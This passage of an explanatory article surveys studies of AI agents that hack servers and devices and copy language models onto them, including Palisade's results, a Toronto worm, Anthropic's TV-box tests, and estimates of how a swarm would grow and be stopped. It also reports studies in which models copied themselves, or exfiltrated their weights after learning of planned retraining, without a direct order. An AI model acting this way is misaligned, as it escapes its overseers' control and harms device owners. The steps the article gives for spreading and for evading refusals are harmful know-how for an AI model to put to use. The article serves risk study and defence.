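The 15 main runs did not fully test this claim. The researchers had too few GPUs to put real ones in every simulated network, so all the runs shared 30 GPUs outside the networks. Each infected machine sent its language model queries back through the chain of machines that had infected it, to the one where the worm had started. Switching off that machine would have cut off every copy's access to the language model.

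The researchers tested the missing step separately on the five machines meant to have GPUs, giving the agent administrator credentials so it did not have to break in. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), the agent set up the model and launched a copy of itself that used it. When the copy could use a model running elsewhere, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded. The design is therefore feasible, but nobody has yet observed this worm spreading through a whole network using only stolen GPUs.

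Such a worm could do only a limited amount in a home because it depends on stronger machines. Few households own a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so infected locks and cameras would need to connect to a capable machine elsewhere. They could stop needing that connection if small models became good enough, and Anthropic has tried running models on consumer devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

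*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence about how large a model has to be to write a program that copies itself. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the copy could make a working copy of its own. Five leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters (the trained numbers that make up a model). None of the 18 models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded. Those models had at most 30 billion parameters, but they were also compressed, which may explain part of the difference.

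### From a definition to a working copy

Researchers were measuring this ability in AI systems well before anyone could demonstrate it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do all of the following without help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or crime
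- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own model and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The definition does not require a system to steal its own weights from its developer, because the researchers, whose team later became METR, wanted it to cover cases in which someone had already leaked or stolen them. An open-weight model's weights are public, so the system does not need to steal them.

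Researchers tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, on 12 tasks that they considered easier than replication in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest ones. On the hardest tasks, the agents often had a sensible plan but could not recover from mistakes. One agent was told to deceive a particular student, who had consented, into revealing a password, but it researched a different person with the same name.

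*RepliBench*, released by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, divided replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. It tested these with 20 families of tasks. The best of seven models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. A model can meet this standard by succeeding in only 7% of single attempts.

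The models could rent computing power but failed an identity check that required a convincing fake ID. They also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. UK AISI tested each ability separately, so a model that passed every task might still be unable to carry out the whole sequence.

UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They remained weakest at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

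### Palisade's complete sequence

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported the first test that combined breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a server, then install a language model and the software needed to run it as an agent. An attempt succeeded only if the new copy answered requests.

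The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because they could not copy their own weights, which stay on their companies' servers. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure whether those models have the skills to replicate a model, not whether they could escape from their developers.

| Model doing the work | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
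|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models, so these percentages are probably too low for the best current models.

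Refusals greatly affected the success rates of some models. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those runs as failures cuts its success rate by more than half. Refusals are weak protection, since Air and colleagues could often avoid them in the Qwen models by describing the task differently. Someone who has downloaded a model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

In another experiment, the researchers set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. It copied itself to the American machine, that copy continued to Finland, and the next one reached India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

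This chain shows that a copy can make further copies, but gives little evidence of how often it would. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first server, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The servers had different flaws, so the rates may have fallen because the later servers were harder targets.

A worm keeps growing only if each copy produces more than one other copy on average. At a 33% success rate, a copy has to attack about three suitable servers to produce one new copy, and at 6% it has to attack about 17. The Toronto worm produced a working copy in 32% of its attempts, and its copies kept retrying machines that had resisted earlier attacks, so it spread even though most attempts failed.

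Anthropic and OpenAI gave these abilities less weight in their safety policies while the abilities were improving. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the list of abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### What the laboratories left out

Both groups chose targets they knew their agents could break into. Every machine in the Toronto test had a planted flaw, whereas in a real company the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones. Palisade told its agent which server to attack, and its servers stored login credentials where real web applications rarely keep them.

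Guan and colleagues reply that they took their flaws from standard catalogues of real weaknesses, some of which criminals were exploiting, and that they wanted to test whether the worm could adapt to different machines. This is a good answer to the charge that the flaws were unrealistic, but it leaves open how far the worm would spread where flaws are rare. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, the worm would spend most of its slow reasoning on the other nine. The objection is weaker for connected devices, which Papernot describes as very easy targets, and Mirai's spread supports his description.

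Suitable GPU servers are much scarcer than vulnerable cameras. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them able to run their worm's model. But many of them are presumably in well-defended data centres.

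The Toronto network was also flat, meaning every machine could reach every other. Large organisations often divide their networks so that a printer cannot contact the payroll server. Guan and colleagues call their layout a worst case and recommend dividing networks as a defence. Many homes are closer to the Toronto layout, with the television, the laptop and the door camera all on the same Wi-Fi.

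Neither experiment included anyone trying to stop the agent. The Toronto machines had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody was watching for intruders. Outside experts made a similar criticism of Palisade's test in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Copying a model of about 119 gigabytes across a company's network would probably attract attention.

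The researchers in Toronto answer that they chose not to teach their worm to hide because doing so would have made it more useful to criminals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts this but considers the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate undetected. That seems right, because a real attacker would add concealment and a real company would have defences, and the experiment does not show whether the concealment would defeat the defences. The Hugging Face attack suggests that defenders might not react quickly, though OpenAI's agents were much more capable than the Toronto model.

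#### The instruction to spread

The models in both experiments spread because people told them to. Air and colleagues state that they measured whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try to on its own. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at replication in its tests by the end of 2025.

Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. In another study they cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. These situations were artificial and the models are old, but the results show that a model can try to copy itself without a direct order if the circumstances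 give it a reason.

One person willing to launch a worm is enough, even if the model has no such inclination. People have built botnets for profit for years, and the components of Palisade's test are public. Renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. Deliberate use by criminals is therefore the more likely danger in the near future, as the experts in Live Science also argue.

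### Stopping copies that share no server

The authorities could disrupt the Kimwolf botnet by taking down its operators' servers, but a fully developed version of the Toronto worm would have no equivalent servers to take down. Each copy would choose its own targets, and copies that survived a clean-up could infect the same machines again.

Ordinary defences would still work against each copy of the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists network segmentation, revocation of stolen credentials, isolation of infected machines and patching. Because the worm needs GPUs, infected GPU machines are also an obvious place for defenders to start. If a company disconnected them all, the agents on its cameras and printers could no longer plan attacks unless they could reach a model somewhere else.

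These worms could spread widely before anyone detects them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, while the Toronto worm reached half its network in five days and Palisade's agent needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy. A household would probably take longer than a company to detect an intrusion.

Defenders could also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, who is a colleague of the Toronto researchers but did not take part in the study, points out that the same technology can find and repair flaws. Companies with engineers can use it this way, but it will do less for a cheap TV box whose maker never issues updates, because someone still has to install the repair.

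Papernot stresses that a human launches the agent and so chooses its goal. But unless that person built in a stop command that works on every copy, they would have no way to recall the worm. Much like the owners of the infected machines, they would have to find the copies and remove them one by one.

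## Anthropic's test of self-copying AI on cheap TV boxes

The Toronto worm could put a small agent program on a camera, but its language model needed a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which hardly any home has. If the model could run on the televisions, cameras and ovens themselves, a worm would no longer need such a powerful machine. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested how close AI is to spreading this way. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. On 12 October 2026, they concluded that small models may be only months away from doing so.

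The Czech news site Centrum.cz sets out the loop that such a model would have to complete:

1. Find another device on the network.
2. Gain the right to run programs on it.
3. Transfer the model's weights and supporting software.
4. Get the model running there (inference).
5. Start again from the new device.

Zhou and Freeman ran four experiments under different conditions, and no model copied itself from one TV box to another in any of them. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters.

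| Experiment | Model | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap hardware | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 real TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Nine types of hardware | Worked on eight |
| Leaving notes for later copies | Qwen3.5-9B | The same kind of set-up task | Success rose from 45% to 61–84% |
| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2 | Eight emulated Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

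The one open-weight model that spread through the network was by far the largest of the three, although TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists self-replication among the things smaller models can already do.

### One model on fifteen boxes

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Devices of this kind made up most of the Kimwolf botnet. No single box could hold Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google that takes up 26 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Each box had 4 gigabytes and needed some of that for its own software.

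A language model is a stack of layers that process text one after another, so the researchers could split it across 15 boxes with two layers on each, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes. To produce a token, which is a word or part of one, the first box runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on through the last box. The process then repeats for the next token. Each token took about 2.6 seconds, so a 100-word answer would take nearly six minutes.

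The researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes, so this experiment tests none of the five steps. It shows only that such hardware can host a model of this size.

The test conditions were favourable, though, with all the boxes on one local network. If the boxes were in 15 different homes, each token would take about 3.3 seconds with an extra 50 milliseconds per hand-over, or 5.6 seconds with an extra 200 milliseconds. Tom's Hardware calls 4 gigabytes of memory a relative luxury for cheap boxes, so a copy outside the laboratory might need more than 15 of them.

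### Unfamiliar hardware and inherited notes

Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI model, unlike conventional malware, could figure out unfamiliar devices by itself. Their evidence is the second experiment, which covers step 4. In it, Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including NVIDIA's small Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, a PC with a gaming graphics card, and data-centre chips from Google and AMD.

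This is good evidence of adaptability but weaker evidence about ovens, because most of these machines are far more powerful than a kitchen appliance and engineers have published plenty of instructions for running language models on them. The processor in an unbranded oven is probably much less well documented.

The third experiment tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-9B could learn from earlier attempts, with each copy leaving notes for the next. According to Infobae, the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time and later generations between 61% and 84%. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from what earlier copies passed on. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on abilities they acquired during their lives.

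Failed attempts would waste many hours on slow hardware, which makes the notes more useful. Zhou and Freeman estimate that one set-up would take Qwen3.5-9B between 28 and 51 hours at the speed of the TV boxes. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a copy that succeeds 45% of the time would need 62 to 113 hours per success, while one that succeeds 84% of the time would need 33 to 61 hours.

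Infobae reports that the small model did no better when it could consult Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, because it could not work out which questions to send. Notes may have worked better because the model could use them without first identifying its problem.

### Eight devices with no login

Only the fourth experiment involved spreading between devices. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers behind a firewall to emulate Android devices and placed an agent on one of them. They told it to find the others, copy files to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four trials and seven in the fifth. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

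GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. The decisions about how to spread came from that server. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator would have no central point to shut off, but switching off the server would have ended the only outbreak they produced.

The emulated devices also accepted commands without a login, so the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. He objects that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not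 demonstrate its headline claim.

Kurtzer is right about what the experiment did not demonstrate. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this, and NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as saying "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's point about the missing login is weaker for this class of product, because some of the boxes Kimwolf infected had left the factory with the same kind of access open to anyone, according to Centrum.cz. Standard Android is better protected, because the owner has to turn this access on and then approve each new connection. The result therefore applies to boxes sold with this access open, but much less to a television from an established brand.

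### Able models do not fit, and small ones cannot finish

Zhou and Freeman say the remaining obstacle is that no model small enough to fit on the devices is yet capable enough to complete the loop. GLM-5.2 is capable enough, but it is about 25 times the size of a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest the researchers count as small. Small models can do many of the steps separately, but they make mistakes when they have to do them all in order.

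Occasional mistakes are enough to stop a small model. If it gets each of the five steps right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the loop about a third of the time. On a TV box, it might work for days before failing.

Even a 30-billion-parameter model needs a group of boxes, and a model that fits easily on one cheap device is much weaker. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes installing a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, compressed to 768 megabytes, on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a nonexistent garage light that was not on the list. One evening with one model proves little in general, but a model that loses track of three devices is far from able to find and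 take over new ones.

Better hardware or better small models can close the gap. TechRadar mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips, which could hold more capable models than a TV box can. But people keep such devices for years, while new models appear every few months, so improvements in small models will probably close most of the gap.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

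Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They measured past progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and extended the trend for models of up to 30 billion parameters. They add that small models able to copy themselves "may be possible soon after". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, says small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, which is a stronger claim than Zhou and Freeman's.

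A small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index without matching it in the network experiment, because the index covers general ability. The model might catch up by answering science questions better and still lose track of the steps halfway through installing software. Infobae notes that the researchers call the index a rough indicator, and it treats the date as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A small model that equalled GLM-5.2 would also only have passed the same simplified test, in which GLM-5.2 ran on a proper server and faced devices with no login. On TV boxes, a small model would have to do the same work at 0.39 tokens per second, and each copy would rely on 15 machines whose owners might unplug them. The forecast is a reasonable guess about the abilities of small models, but it gives little indication of when a real outbreak could begin.

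Later evidence from the research group Epoch AI covers the best open-weight models rather than small ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, leads the open-weight models in cybersecurity. It scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, so anyone can download hacking skills that were recently at the frontier. This supports the direction of the forecast but leaves open how soon those skills will fit into a model with 30 billion parameters. A trend for small models on cybersecurity tasks alone would be a better basis for the date than the general index.

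Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models and, as Infobae points out, benefits if people see open weights as the danger. That is a reason to check how Anthropic describes the results, but it does not make them false. The researchers themselves reported the most important limits, such as the missing login and the rough index.

### Speed, traffic and forty processors

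Tom's Hardware mainly objects that a replicator on such boxes would be absurdly slow. At the boxes' measured speed, Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours to set up one new copy. Conventional malware can start running on a new machine within seconds, and a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

The process is slow because the boxes' hardware is slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, a box generates roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours. A graphics card running at 50 tokens per second would generate as many in 33 to 70 minutes, which is close to the 30 to 60 minutes per copy that Air and colleagues measured on rented servers. An outbreak would therefore speed up if it reached better hardware.

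Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time, even at the fastest set-up time of 28 hours per device. An attack could take less time than this, because the figure adds up the work of copies that would run simultaneously and assumes that a model sets up every device from the beginning. Tom's Hardware suggests that an attacker could leave the routine work to conventional code and use the model only when something unexpected happened.

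#### Whether anyone would notice the traffic

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said of Palisade's experiment that moving a model means moving gigabytes of data. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop.

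The comparison applies better to an office than to a home. A 26-gigabyte model split across 15 boxes comes to about 1.7 gigabytes per box, roughly the size of a film, which is what these boxes are made to download. Most households also have nobody monitoring the network. But an internet provider could look for the unusual pattern of connections, because a TV box has no ordinary reason to exchange data all day with 14 others in strangers' homes.

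TechRadar reports that Zhou and Freeman see a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours defenders. A replicator that hides its traffic spreads even more slowly. It could download the weights from a public repository instead of sending them from box to box, but the repository's operator could then block the downloads.

#### Two million boxes and 40 H100s

A fleet of two million devices, the size of Kimwolf, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B at 15 boxes per copy. Together, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens per second, which Zhou and Freeman estimate is equivalent to at most about 40 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware finds this total unimpressive for two million infected devices, and Centrum.cz likewise says it would not be a supercomputer.

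This is a strong objection to the idea that household devices could secretly run a powerful AI, since anyone who wanted that much computing power could rent it far more easily. But it does little to rule out harm from the swarm, because Kimwolf did its damage by sending traffic, which takes no reasoning. The models would need only enough computing power to keep the swarm spreading, and the harm would come through the boxes' internet connections.

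### Growth against removal

Whether a swarm could reach that size depends on how quickly its copies multiply and how quickly people remove them. The following estimate, which is not Zhou and Freeman's own, combines their set-up times with clean-up rates from the European trial on Mirai, in which 92% of quarantined customers and 74% of those who were not notified were free of the malware after 14 days.

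If no copies are removed, one copy becomes 133,000 after about 17 doublings, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, this takes 50 to 106 days.

If infected boxes drop out at a constant rate, the share still infected after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*L*), where *L* is the average time a box stays infected. With quarantine, 8% of boxes are still infected after 14 days, so *L* = 14/ln(1/0.08), or about 5.5 days. A copy that needs all 15 boxes fails when it loses any one of them, which takes *L*/15 on average.

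| | Quarantined | Not notified |
|---|---|---|
| Clean after 14 days | 92% | 74% |
| Average time a box stays infected | 5.5 days | 10.4 days |
| Average time until a copy loses one of its 15 boxes | 9 hours | 17 hours |
| Chance that all 15 last 71 hours | 0.03% | 1.4% |

A copy would therefore almost always break down before it had set up the next one, even if the internet provider did nothing. For the swarm to grow, more than half of the copies would have to survive each set-up period. Boxes would then have to stay infected for an average of 64 days at the faster set-up speed, or 135 days at the slower one.

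The estimate depends on three assumptions, each of which could be wrong in a way that helps the swarm survive. The first is that infected boxes are cleaned at a constant rate. In the trial, half of the quarantined customers were clean within 26 hours but the rest took much longer, so some boxes would stay infected for a long time, and copies running on them could survive.

The second is that a copy has no spare boxes. If it stored each pair of layers on two boxes, it could keep running after losing one, but with 30 boxes in use it would need a replacement about every four to eight hours. Managing those replacements is harder than anything the small models did in the experiments, though conventional code might handle much of it.

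The third is that Mirai's clean-up rates also apply to a self-copying AI. A restart usually removed Mirai, but a replicator that saved itself to the box's storage could survive one. Quarantine also does nothing about infections the provider cannot detect.

The number of boxes per copy matters just as much. Suppose a 9-billion-parameter model fitted on three boxes and took 28 to 51 hours to set up the next copy. Under the same removal rates, it would lose its first box after an average of 44 hours with quarantine and 83 hours without. Without quarantine, the swarm would grow. With quarantine, it would barely grow if set-up took 28 hours and would shrink if it took 51. A capable model of that size would therefore be much more dangerous than one that needs 15 boxes.

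### Stopping a swarm with no centre

People told the models to spread, as in the Toronto and Palisade experiments. Zhou and Freeman still expect agents to run on all kinds of hardware in the future, some of it outside human control, and they present this as a prediction that goes beyond their experiments.

They are also unsure what form self-copying AI would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on one possibility, a slow "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured devices. Their alternatives include a powerful model that breaks into data centres and one that tricks people into paying for its computing power. TechRadar adds a version that uses stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI service. It would avoid the memory limits of a TV box, but the provider could stop it by cancelling the credentials.

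With the slime mould, the owner of any one of a copy's 15 boxes could break that copy by unplugging the television, without knowing it was there. No one could stop the whole swarm this way, because each owner controls one box and each internet provider controls only its own customers' connections. If a provider quarantined every infected home on its network, copies on other networks could still return.

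Zhou and Freeman therefore also want fewer devices that are easy to infect. NDTV quotes their example of the United Kingdom, where the rules no longer allow default passwords on connected products. Having fewer vulnerable devices would also protect against ordinary botnets, so it would help even if the forecast is wrong. Such rules do little for boxes already in use. Centrum.cz advises owners to disconnect and replace boxes that are uncertified and get no security updates.
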